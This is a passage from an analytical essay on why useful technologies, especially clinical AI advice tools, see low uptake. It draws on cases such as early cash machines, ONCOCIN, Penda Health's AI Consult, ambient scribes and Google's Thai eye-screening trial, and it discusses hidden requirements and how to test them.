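Barclays opened its first cash machine in Enfield, north London, on 27 June 1967, using equipment from De La Rue. The Westminster Bank followed on 31 July with a machine from Chubb. According to Bátiz-Lazo and Reid, Barclays had exclusive rights to De La Rue's machine, which slowed its spread. Chubb sold to any bank and soon had a queue of buyers. Five days after launching its first machine, the Westminster proposed ordering 40 more, for £95,000, to avoid the queue.

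The two machines did similar jobs, so the contract seems to explain the difference in sales. De La Rue had doubts about its machine's security, which could have put buyers off. But Midland Bank's testers found Chubb's cards easy to defeat too, and other banks still bought from Chubb.

Standard cards made the machines more useful. The magnetic stripe became an American standard in 1969 and an international one two years later. In 1973 IBM introduced a machine connected by telephone line to the bank's central computer, so customers could check balances and make deposits as well as withdraw cash. Banks began to put these machines in supermarkets and department stores. Shared networks also helped. If four banks with 25 machines each accept one another's cards, every customer can use 100 machines without any bank buying more. Four institutions in Cincinnati were sharing a network by 1977.

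Computers and data lines became cheaper, and in 1996 the main American networks began to let cash machine owners charge other banks' customers for withdrawals. A machine in a corner shop could then pay for itself. By industry counts, the number of machines in the United States roughly doubled over the next four years. IBM puts the worldwide total at more than 3.2 million.

### Firms that have AI and use it little

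Companies' use of AI also seems to be at an early stage. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but 89 per cent of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

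The technology was already good enough to help in particular jobs, and Yotzov and colleagues cite studies that found large gains in customer support, writing and programming. The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their own firms by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years, after almost no gain in the previous three. Models have improved a great deal since the survey, so use and gains may both be higher now.

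Other counts differ widely. The US Census Bureau's survey found that 18 per cent of American businesses were using AI in December 2025. Yotzov and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in timing, wording and the mix of firms. In another survey of executives, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, nearly 750 corporate executives did report productivity gains, the largest in finance and highly skilled services. Both executive surveys rely on respondents' impressions, so neither establishes how much output has changed.

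Some of the findings closely match the history of the electric motor. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger firms, and McElheran and colleagues found that older factories suffered most of the early losses. A young firm, like someone building a new factory in 1910, has less to replace. Other findings suggest that the task matters too. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that only 22.8 per cent of American plants used any AI in 2021, and cited a lack of applicable uses as well as cost.

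*What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana, 2025) uses a dataset in which Anthropic matched four million conversations with its AI model Claude to a government list of work tasks, and scores each task for qualities such as creativity, complexity and routine. Five per cent of the tasks accounted for 59 per cent of the conversations, and people used Claude most for creative, complex work with little routine. A subscription costs the same whatever the user asks, so its price cannot explain why some tasks attract so much more use than others. But some tasks come up more often, and the data do not show how many chances each one gave people to use Claude. The cost of preparing company data for the software may also vary from task to task.

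### When investment is the price of a hidden requirement

Lee (2026), in *Position*, a paper on forecasting AI's effects on work, warns that "capability does not imply adoption". Lee lists factors that decide use, including costs, complementary investments, managers' beliefs, workers' acceptance and whether the output is good enough for the next step in the work. The list includes all three explanations of low uptake, and its items overlap.

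The hospital pager alarm described earlier sends its message correctly, but pagers get no signal in the basement ward. The hospital can install a transmitter there or replace the pager message with a wired bell. In the Zave–Jackson formula, the transmitter makes the domain assumption (K) true, and the bell changes the specification (S). An economist who called the transmitter a complementary investment and a requirements engineer who said it met a hidden requirement would be describing the same purchase.

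The same is true of the factories. Manufacturers specified a motor that would turn the shaft, and they got one. They also needed to move materials quickly between machines, and the shaft prevented that however well it turned. The rebuilt factories David describes were expensive because they met that requirement. McElheran and colleagues found something similar in older plants that had adopted AI, where about half of the productivity loss was associated with dropping structured management practices that had worked before. Restoring those practices would take time and money, but a manager would first have to notice that the plant needed them.

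Disagreement remains over whether time and money are enough to raise uptake or the system itself has to change. Time is enough when the missing piece is outside the machine and already on its way, as cheap electricity was in 1914. Money is enough when the owner can buy the missing piece, such as a transmitter or a training course. Neither helps if the fault is in the machine. The English clinicians with the muscle and joint tool and the German doctors with the blood infection tool did not have to buy anything, yet most of them seldom used them. They lacked time or an easy way to reach the tool, and a subsidy to their employers would not have changed either unless it was spent on redesigning the tool or the working day.

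The successes cited by people who argue that uptake just takes time usually involved redesign as well. Engineers replaced a factory's one large motor with many small ones, and shared calendars became easier to use. The cash machines that spread to every high street, unlike those of 1967, read a standard card and checked the customer's account. In each case, time and money mattered partly because people used them to change the system. The hospital payments are the best evidence for the view that incentives decide uptake, because they raised adoption within a few years, although they too came with conditions on the software.

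Cost alone can also explain low uptake. The price of a CarePod membership and the economics of Amazon Go's shops were serious obstacles, whatever the machines did for customers. A subsidy can help show whether the obstacle is cost or an unmet requirement. If it is cost, use should rise on most kinds of occasion once someone else pays. If the system fails to meet a requirement, owners will install it but people will keep avoiding it on the same occasions as before.

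Anyone can defend an unpopular machine by saying that it needs more time, or criticise it by finding a requirement it missed. David warns against using the motor to argue for more time. He writes that gains from a new technology are not guaranteed and that some of the investment goes into "blind alleys" that people eventually abandon. Historians also write more about the technologies that eventually succeeded than about the ones that never did. A request for more time is therefore more convincing if the person making it says what is missing and when it should arrive. A factory owner in 1910 could have pointed to cheaper power and the date when the old building would wear out.

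## Whether use rises once the missing requirement is met

The direct way to test a hidden requirement is to meet it, change nothing else and see whether use rises. Few organisations have done this, as most changed several things at once or counted use differently before and after. Amazon's Just Walk Out, for example, spread through stadiums and hospitals after failing in supermarkets, but the businesses that bought it were self-selected. The studies closest to a proper test come from medicine.

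### A program built around the clinic's own form

MYCIN's builders made the first attempt to avoid the obstacles that had kept it off the wards. In 1979 they began designing ONCOCIN, a program to advise doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental chemotherapy plans, whose details are hard to remember. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the team chose this subject because it suited the conditions in which doctors would use the program.

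Doctors in the clinic already filled in a paper flow sheet at each visit, and ONCOCIN replaced it with a similar form on screen. Filling in the form took 5 to 7 minutes, compared with up to an hour for a session with MYCIN, and doctors could use the system alone after half an hour's training. They typed on a pad of 21 keys, with the digits laid out as on a push-button telephone and labels such as "Next Blank" instead of computer jargon. They could enter facts in any order and skip nearly everything except two blood counts and any recent radiotherapy. A second program worked out the treatment while they typed, so the advice was usually ready when they finished.

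The clinic started using ONCOCIN in May 1981, and the doctors' complaints revealed requirements that nearly two years of planning had missed. When the program needed a fact that was not on the flow sheet, it interrupted the doctor to ask for it. The team moved such questions to a later part of the sheet and made them optional. The program also required a reason for every small dose change, although a doctor might only have chosen a more convenient pill size. The team's cancer specialists then set a range for each drug within which the program accepted changes without requiring a reason.

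Some doctors asked whether the program could also print a progress note for the visit. The builders added this feature, which saved doctors from dictating a note, and reported that it immediately made the program more attractive. The printed note did not improve the advice, so its effect is good evidence that doctors wanted a program to reduce their work. But the builders judged its appeal by impression and did not publish how many eligible visits involved the program. ONCOCIN also differed from MYCIN in its subject and users, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the better design.

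In 1984 the builders still called ONCOCIN "an exception to the daily routine" because it covered few patients. Three protocols were in use, and a fourth was awaiting tests. A data manager trained the doctors, kept the records current and stayed on hand whenever the program ran, a job the builders considered crucial. They hoped to move the program to single-user workstations and take it to other hospitals, but it did not spread. Each new hospital would have needed the machines, a data manager and someone to encode its protocols. These requirements are a more plausible reason than doctors' dislike of the program, since the doctors who had it could get it changed when it annoyed them.

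### A button that clinicians often left alone

Penda Health, a Kenyan company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, later redesigned a single advice program without changing its subject or users. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a year's internship and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In February 2024 Penda added the program, called AI Consult, to its electronic patient record. The clinician clicked a button and chose a type of feedback, and an OpenAI language model commented on the notes written so far.

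Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, counted 258,106 visits over the next eight months. Clinicians used the tool in 21.7 per cent of these visits overall, but the monthly share rose from 4 to 47 per cent. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reported that use eventually reached about 60 per cent.

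The tool barely changed while use was climbing. Penda added one new type of feedback in September, but clinicians seldom chose it. They also received repeated training and help from colleagues, and some told interviewers that they had at first doubted the tool or feared it would replace them. Clinicians' misjudgement of the tool therefore probably explains part of the low early uptake.

Clinicians still did not press the button when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues attributed this to overconfidence and advised designers to stop relying on clinicians to ask for help. Skipping the tool could also be sensible for a clinician with little time. A clinical officer interviewed for Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) may see five or six patients an hour. Later evidence favours the overconfidence explanation. Penda ran a new version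 in the background for clinicians who could not see its advice, and it flagged a serious problem in the notes at some point in 45 to 50 per cent of their visits. These ratings came from the program itself, but independent doctors also found more errors in the visits it marked as serious.

Clinicians who asked for the tool's advice often did not act on it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which a clinician had asked for the longest type of feedback. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99 per cent of these visits, but the clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 per cent. Clinicians used the tool in 46.8 per cent of all visits during those months. If they had acted on the shorter types of feedback equally often, the tool would have led to changes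 in the notes in about 18 per cent of all visits (0.468 × 0.38 ≈ 0.18).

Clinicians were also poor at telling good advice from bad. Reviewers found a safety problem in the clinician's first notes in 547 visits, and the tool's advice led to a full or partial correction in only 118 (22 per cent). The tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and the clinician's final notes reflected it in 67 (58 per cent). The second percentage probably exaggerates how readily clinicians accepted bad advice. In most of the cases that reviewers rated as major, the tool had failed to object to a mistake the clinician had already made, so the clinician may have just kept to the original plan.

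### Advice that arrives without a request

Penda's second version, introduced in January 2025, removed the button. The program now reads the notes whenever the clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis, after typing in it. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red warning appears over the notes, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but may reject it.

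Making this work took many small changes, several of which met requirements that nobody had written down. Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. Tests showed that by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Late in the process, Penda added the green tick because without it clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was coming. Early versions gave red warnings for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians at these busy clinics could not realistically fill, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

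From 30 January to 18 April 2025, half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics had the new version. The study covered 39,849 visits. Because the program now ran at every visit, the old measure of use was no longer informative. Penda instead counted the visits "left in red", where some part of the notes still had a red warning when the program last checked it. For clinicians without the tool, it used the warnings they would have seen.

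In the first month, both groups left 35 to 40 per cent of visits in red, so removing the need to ask had done little to make clinicians act. Penda's staff watched them work and found that the program often answered too slowly to be useful, which the tests before release had not shown. Engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. From March, Penda also had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, praised those who used the tool well and sent each clinician a comparison of their record with their peers'. The share left in red then fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the others.

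Speed was the kind of hidden requirement this test is meant to find. But the faster program and the campaign arrived at nearly the same time. Coaching might have corrected the clinicians' misjudgement of the tool, and praise and rankings gave them an incentive, so the fall from about 40 to 20 per cent fits all three explanations of low uptake. Some clinicians also had to change their habits, because they had been writing up visits after the patient had collected the medicine, and no improvement to the software would have let them act on its advice in time.

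A lower share of visits left in red could also mean that clinicians had learnt to write notes that satisfied the program. To check the quality of care, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the months with coaching, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. In the first month the reductions were 6 and 4 per cent, which could be due to chance. The raters saw only the notes, so a fuller note may have earned a better mark for the same care. Two raters judging the same visit also agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. Patients in both groups were about equally likely to report feeling better. OpenAI, which supplies the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

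The study compared the new version with no tool, so it can't show how much better the new version did than the button. Testing the hidden-requirements view requires the second comparison.

### The same tool without the campaign

A randomised trial began four days after the rollout ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the second version and enrolled 9,691 patients. They added no incentives to use it.

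Treatment failed, for instance because symptoms persisted or the patient needed emergency care, in 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. Michigan Public reported a 23 per cent decrease in failures, but that figure is adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, and even the adjusted difference could be due to chance. One of the researchers said failure is so rare in these clinics that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Reviewers again rated the notes and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool more highly.

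The trial also measured how often clinicians followed the advice when nobody urged them to. Reviewers examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. Reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4 per cent of cases. Clinicians therefore still passed over much good advice, even though they no longer had to click to see it.

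| Period | Version and conditions | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to September 2024 | Button, with training | Visits in which the clinician used the tool | Rose from 4% to 47% |
| July to September 2024 | Button | Reviewed uses after which the clinician changed nothing | 62% |
| February 2025 | Automatic, slow at first | Visits left in red, with and without the tool | 35–40% in both groups |
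| March to April 2025 | Automatic and faster, with coaching and rankings | Visits left in red, with and without the tool | 20% and 40% |
| April to July 2025 | Automatic, no added incentives | Reviewed red warnings followed in full | 19.5% |

The table can't be read as a history of rising or falling use, because the measure changes with almost every row. Ignoring a suggestion about a mild cold, for example, is different from ignoring a red warning. The trial's control group may also have learnt from the tool. During the rollout, clinicians with the new version began to make fewer of the mistakes that triggered a first red warning, and some of them were probably in the control group a few weeks later.

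### The nurses who made an alarm work

Penda found that clinicians needed help from people as well as software to act on advice. Duke University Hospital had met a similar requirement with Sepsis Watch, a program introduced in 2018 that estimates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis. The hospital had nurses on its rapid response team watch the scores on a tablet and telephone the emergency doctor when a patient's risk was high.

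*Repairing Innovation* (2020), by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, describes how much work this took. A nurse from another department had to telephone a busy doctor, often a stranger, about the doctor's own patient. The program gave a risk but no reason for it, so nurses searched the patient's record for one before they called. They also learnt when to call and how to phrase the warning so that the doctor would not take offence. Elish and Watkins call this repair work because it mended the disruption the new system caused.

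The software's specification did not cover this work, and without it doctors might have dismissed the alarm as they do many others. The nurses supplied the missing requirement without any change to the software. Elish and Watkins relied mainly on interviews and did not compare the calls with an alarm sent straight to the doctor's screen, so their account explains convincingly how the nurses helped but not how much they changed the doctors' response. The arrangement also had the problem that Grudin found in shared calendars, because the nurses did the extra work while much of the benefit went to others.

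### Software that writes the doctor's notes

The ambient AI scribe is a modern successor to ONCOCIN's printed progress note. It records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note from it. If doctors made little use of earlier medical programs mainly because the programs gave them more work, they should use a scribe, which takes work away, at most visits.

Doctors who have access to AI scribes often don't use them. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025), a randomised trial of two scribes with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that doctors used them in roughly three visits out of ten. Large totals can hide similarly low use. *Beyond human ears* cites an American health system where more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in over 2.5 million visits in 14 months, or about 25 visits a month each. A doctor who sees 20 patients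 a day would see that many in a day and a quarter. Many of these doctors probably started partway through the period, though, which would make their actual monthly use higher.

The time saved may be too small to change habits. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which users cut their time per note from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes. Non-users went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes over the same period, so the scribe accounts for perhaps 12 seconds a visit. In another study, 19 clinicians who used a scribe in more than 60 per cent of their visits saved 1.8 minutes each time. Frequent use may increase the savings, or clinicians who save more time may be more likely to keep using the scribe.

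The draft must also be good enough to sign. One doctor quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* intended to keep using the software but said it could not produce a note "appropriate for closure and billing". Another doctor in the study said it saved 15 minutes a day. A scribe may therefore write an accurate summary and still leave the doctor much of the work, depending on what the notes are for.

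Doctors who use a scribe in three visits out of ten may also be choosing well, if the other seven need only a line or two of notes. A record of use by length and type of visit could show this. Comparing users with non-users cannot show it, because doctors choose for themselves whether to use the scribe. In the Stanford emergency department covered by *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, each doctor decided at every visit whether to switch the scribe on, so the visits with and without it may already have differed in other ways.

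### What the pooled studies can show

Kouri, Yamada and colleagues looked for patterns across many systems in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (2022). They searched for controlled trials of advice software that clinicians were free to ignore and found 443 that met their other conditions. Of these, 55 (12.4 per cent) reported uptake. The share that did so was 11.9 per cent up to 2011, when new reporting guidelines called for this figure, and 13.2 per cent afterwards.

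Average uptake across the 55 pooled studies was 34.2 per cent, the figure that the later review of hospital systems cites. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 47 per cent. Measured uptake also depended on what researchers counted. It was 26.1 per cent when they counted single events, such as alerts, and 65.6 per cent when they counted clinicians who had used the system at least once. Researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing figures, so Kouri and colleagues suspect that real uptake is lower than the published average.

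They then used meta-regression, which treats each study as one data point, to look for features associated with higher uptake. They graded the systems on 52 features and found two. One was that the team had formally checked whether the patient data the software needed were available and of good quality. In the Zave–Jackson formula, that amounts to testing a domain assumption (K). The other was that the team had identified and dealt with other barriers to following the software's recommendations, such as the cost of a drug.

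The associations look large but uncertain. In the meta-regression, checking the data was associated with odds of use about 3.4 times as high. The odds are the chance that a system is used divided by the chance that it is not. For a system with 25 per cent uptake, the odds are 1 to 3, and multiplying them by 3.4 gives an uptake of about 53 per cent, with a plausible range of 30 to 75 per cent. Dealing with other barriers had a still larger association with use, but only seven of the 58 systems in the analysis had that feature.

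These results fit the hidden-requirements view but do little to confirm it. Kouri and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and if none of the 52 features mattered, testing each at the usual 5 per cent threshold would still produce two or three significant results by chance. Teams that check their data carefully are probably careful in other ways that no one graded. Some plausible features also varied too little to test. For example, 52 of the 55 studies had software that gave advice when and where the clinician needed it, so the analysis could hardly show whether that matters.

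Five of the 55 studies came closer to a direct test because each gave two groups different systems. They tested, among other things, whether interrupting doctors improves care for heart failure and whether highlighting printed prompts gets more response from paediatricians. The pooled analysis treated each group as a separate trial, which discards the studies' most useful information, the difference in use between two designs in the same place.

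Low uptake also limits what the software can achieve. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, a 2020 meta-analysis in the BMJ by Kwan and colleagues, found that such systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points on average. If uptake in those trials was also 34.2 per cent and the software helped only when somebody used it, the gain when it was used would be about 17 points (5.8 ÷ 0.342). This figure is rough because the two analyses cover different sets of trials, and reluctant users might not gain as much as willing ones.

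### A trial that would settle the question

Before-and-after comparisons can credit a change with a rise in use that it did not cause. With AI Consult, use of the button was already rising steeply when Penda replaced it, so almost any change at that point would have seemed to work. Organisations also tend to redesign a system when use is unusually low, and use may then recover by itself. The American payments for electronic records changed the financial incentive and the software together, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

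A convincing trial would give everyone the same advice and vary only how they receive it. Penda could randomly assign clinicians to the button or the automatic version, with the same model and thresholds, and randomly choose half of each group for coaching. The results below are invented, and each figure is the share of sound warnings that clinicians act on.

| What was holding use back | Button | Automatic | Button and coaching | Automatic and coaching |
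|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having to ask | 20% | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| Doubts about the tool | 20% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Both together | 20% | 20% | 20% | 35% |

In the first row, the design affects use with or without coaching for clinicians, as the hidden-requirements view predicts. In the second, coaching works equally well with the old design, which suggests that people had misjudged a good tool. The pattern in the third row is the hardest to detect, and researchers who tried only one change could easily mistake it for proof of either view. Giving some clinicians longer appointments would test whether lack of time was the obstacle.

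The trial could be much smaller than one that looks for better health, because clinicians act on warnings far more often than treatments fail. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent in the share of warnings clinicians act on needs about 300 independent warnings in each group (16 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 0.1²). Warnings to the same clinician are not independent, because some people heed advice more than others. If each clinician received 90 warnings and habits differed moderately between them, each group might need ten times as many, about 3,000 warnings from 33 clinicians. Penda's rollout involved 106 clinicians, which would be enough to measure the effects of design and coaching separately, but probably not to identify the third pattern with confidence.

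Blinded reviewers would have to judge whether each warning was right, and the researchers would count how often clinicians followed wrong warnings as well as right ones. Otherwise a design that led clinicians to follow every warning would look like a success. The trial should also last about a year, since use of the first version was still rising after eight months. It could still only test a requirement that someone had already identified.

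## Whether hidden requirements can be found before release

Someone has to think of a hidden requirement before anyone can test it, and this costs less before release than after people have ignored the system. Optimists believe designers can usually identify these requirements before release if they watch the work instead of relying on what people say about it. Sceptics reply that a new tool changes the work, so some requirements become clear only when people use it.

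### What ship surveyors left out

*Knowns and Unknowns*, by Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, compares what users said with what observers saw at DNV, which inspects ships so that their owners can insure them and sail in international waters. DNV was replacing the software that its roughly 1,000 surveyors used to plan inspections and record faults. The developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, and every two or three months they asked the same group to try new features on a video call.

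The researchers interviewed nine people, three of them surveyors. They also spent more than 80 hours with surveyors at work, crawling through storage tanks and climbing crane towers. The job they saw was more complex than the surveyors had described.

DNV expected surveyors to record faults in its app as they went round the ship. The surveyors had time for this only in short, unpredictable breaks, such as when the crew tested a tank for gas before letting anyone in. Recording a fault took many taps through menus, and the app's names for parts of the ship did not always make sense to them, so they took photographs or wrote notes by hand instead. The app worked, but it didn't suit a job full of interruptions, which the surveyors had not thought to mention.

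DNV had also added a chat function, hoping to store surveyors' solutions to hard problems for colleagues to read later. Surveyors used it for simple questions and phoned colleagues about hard ones, because someone on the phone can ask questions and settle the matter in minutes. The developers also did not know that surveyors and captains planned the day together over drawings and checklists, sometimes on the surveyor's screen. These meetings help surveyors get on good terms with the crew, who will then open hatches and stop maintenance work to help.

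Interviews missed these points for different reasons. Some of the knowledge was tacit. One surveyor decided within minutes of boarding to check every explosion-proof light, and could explain the choice only as experience and a "gut feeling". Other facts were easy to state, but the surveyors thought them irrelevant to software. The developers also narrowed the answers in the workshop by asking about the existing features and what was missing from them.

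The comparison is weighted towards observation, because the researchers observed for 80 hours but interviewed only three surveyors. Longer interviews might have revealed the telephone calls, which one surveyor explained clearly. Sporsem and colleagues think a week in the field may well save more than it costs in travel, safety equipment and developers' time, but they did not measure the savings. They accept that finding a new requirement this way depends partly on luck, and that people may behave differently when watched.

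Interviewing people where they work is a less demanding compromise. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists about AI, at their lab benches where possible, so that the scientists could demonstrate a step or point to a tool while talking. Scientists whose clean rooms were closed to visitors brought photographs. Hou and colleagues say the setting led to more nuanced answers.

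### What mock-ups, silent running and pilots add

A mock-up stands in for the planned system, either as a sketch on paper or as a hidden person doing the machine's job, like the experts who typed advice to Microsoft's Excel users. It lets designers see how people respond to help before building the system. A written scenario, which is a short story about someone using the planned system, takes even less work. Carroll argues in *Five reasons for scenario-based design* that scenarios are concrete but flexible, which helps when the design keeps changing. Both methods are limited because they are used away from the real work setting. DNV's surveyors, for example, tried new features on a video call, with no crew waiting to let them into a tank.

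In silent running, the system works on live cases but nobody sees its output. Google did this with software that looks for breast cancer in X-rays, at 12 screening sites in London. According to Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, the team tested domain assumptions by checking that the software connected to the clinics' systems, that it selected the right cases, and that the incoming data had not drifted from what was expected. The team also adjusted the software's threshold to suit local conditions. In the pooled trials of medical advice software, teams that had formally checked their data tended to have higher uptake.

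Silent running can't show how people will react to the software's output, because they don't see it. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* reports that some doctors distrusted the output in a companion study of the same software.

A small pilot gives the first count of real use. Its logs can show whether people open the system, act on its output and come back, but they seldom show why people stop. At DNV, a log would have shown that surveyors entered few faults in the app during inspections, but not that their breaks were too short to do so. Someone had to be on deck to see that. A manager with only the log might have blamed the surveyors' attitude, especially as one surveyor had told the researchers, "we don't like change".

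### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's trial of an eye-screening system in Thailand is the best-known case of researchers finding hidden requirements by observation. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early detection can often prevent. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60 per cent of people with diabetes every year, but the country had about 4.5 million of them and only 200 retinal specialists.

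*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how screening worked before the system was introduced. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and e-mailed the normal-looking images to a specialist in batches covering several weeks each. The specialist typically replied in one or two weeks. Some nurses sent worrying images by instant message and usually waited days for a reply. Most nurses could recognise disease but not grade it. As one said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

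*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports a wait of up to ten weeks for screening results. Google's software could detect signs of diabetic retinopathy with more than 90 per cent accuracy and, in principle, give a result within ten minutes. Google had also tested its algorithm on 25,326 images from Thailand's screening programme, but all of them were clear enough to grade.

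Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics that were trying the system to observe and interview the nurses. Google had designed the software to reject poor photographs, because a blur or a dark patch can hide disease. But the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in badly lit rooms, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Under the trial's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses resented this when they could see no disease in the photograph, and some lost time retaking or editing images.

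The software ran on remote computers, so nurses had to upload every photograph over the clinic's internet connection. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds and that connections sometimes failed. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours, or one every 12 minutes. If nurses sent one photograph of each eye, uploads took two to three of every 12 minutes, so the connection was probably only part of the delay.

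Patients also had to consider the time, expense and travel a referral would involve, and some could not easily take a day off work or had no car. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, these concerns led some nurses to discourage patients from joining the study. The software's logs would not record this low uptake, because those patients never reached the camera.

The researchers changed the rules in response. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside the patients' records, so that only patients who needed the journey had to make it. Google later held design workshops with nurses and specialists at clinics due to receive the system. Beede doesn't report how many patients agreed to take part before and after the change, so the case shows how the team found the requirements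 but not how much uptake improved when it met them.

The system remained accurate in Thailand's national programme. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports an accuracy of 94.7 per cent for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The trial referred 2,412 of them (31.5 per cent) because of eye disease, poor vision or ungradable images. A developer who looked only at the accuracy would not have learnt about the journeys these referrals involved.

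*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) argues that the nurses and patients could have prevented the oversights. That is plausible for the lighting and the connections, which Google could have checked by visiting a clinic and uploading a file. But the nurses knew that their rooms were dark, while Google's engineers knew that the software rejected dark photographs, so interviewing either group alone could have missed the problem. Running the software silently on photographs from those clinics would have revealed the rejection rate before any patient had to travel.

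Later use of the system suggests that such problems need not end a deployment. Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* reports more than 600,000 screenings worldwide, though this total does not measure uptake. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a tool designed around an existing routine at Spain's University Hospital of Navarre, which had run a screening programme since 2015. Its requirements ruled out the commercial devices, so researchers built a custom tool and connected it to the hospital's information system in July 2020. Five years of routine screening had given the hospital a settled task to describe, which the Thai clinics lacked because their rooms and internet connections varied.

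### Researchers who joined a security team

For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) placed two doctoral students for six months in the team that watches a multinational company's network for attacks. The team worked remotely, so the students joined its video meetings, followed analysts through shared screens and did some of the same tasks. They then built tools with a language model that ran on the company's own computers, because analysts could not paste confidential alerts into a public chatbot.

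One tool helped analysts write queries to search the company's records of network activity. The company's security supplier released a similar AI tool during the fieldwork, but it had no access to some important records and produced queries much like the examples in its manual. The students' first version had nearly the same fault, because all but one of its examples came from the supplier's website. This version also could not accept the details of an alert as input, so it filled in generic or invented values. Analysts complained that it disrupted their work.

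The students added a separate box for pasting in records and asked the analysts for examples from real investigations. The analysts were busy and gave few until the team's director told them to contribute. The analysts then reported using the tool more often and finding it much less disruptive. After the students had left, one analyst described using it only when needed, which is appropriate for an occasional task.

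These reports are encouraging but weak evidence of uptake. Hahn and colleagues do not count how often analysts used the query tool or how often they could have. The analysts were talking to people who had worked beside them for months and built the tools at their request. Better examples, the extra box and growing trust in the students came at about the same time, so any of them could explain the change. A manager's support also helped, and another company might not provide it.

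By joining the team, the students learned which jobs were tedious enough to be worth automating, but they learned that analysts wanted a separate box for records only after people had tried the first version. They also could not meet every requirement they found. A tool for spotting computers that had stopped reporting to the supplier's system needed to fetch data by itself, but the students never got approval for that, so analysts had to supply the data by hand.

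### Requirements that appear only with use

In 1991 John Carroll, Wendy Kellogg and Mary Beth Rosson named this problem the task-artifact cycle. Designers study a task and build a tool for it. The tool makes some things possible and rules out others, so people change how they do the task. The changed task has new requirements, and the designers start again. Hertzum writes in *Project designs for student design projects* that the new situation is unknown at the outset and that designers and users come to understand it only gradually.

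In the Thai trial, for example, a specialist's answer under the old system came back days or weeks after the photograph. With the new system, the nurse might have to tell a patient within minutes to travel to another clinic, and so needed a way to discuss the cost of the journey during the check-up. Google's researchers would not have seen that conversation however long they watched the old routine, because it was not yet part of it.

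Some hidden requirements exist before a tool is introduced, and the argument does not apply to them. The Thai clinics were dark and had slow internet connections before any software arrived, and DNV's surveyors were already telephoning one another. Nobody appears to have measured what share of hidden requirements a new tool creates, and that share probably varies with how much the tool changes the job.

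The cycle can also begin before release. Bad advice from Microsoft's hidden experts led some users to try features they did not need, and the researchers saw this problem years before the Office Assistant went on sale. Mock-ups and pilots therefore reveal some of the requirements that a tool creates, at least those that show up quickly. But a pilot lasting a few weeks would have missed most of the workarounds for hospital advice software, because they appeared after years of use.

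### A procedure, worked on discharge letters

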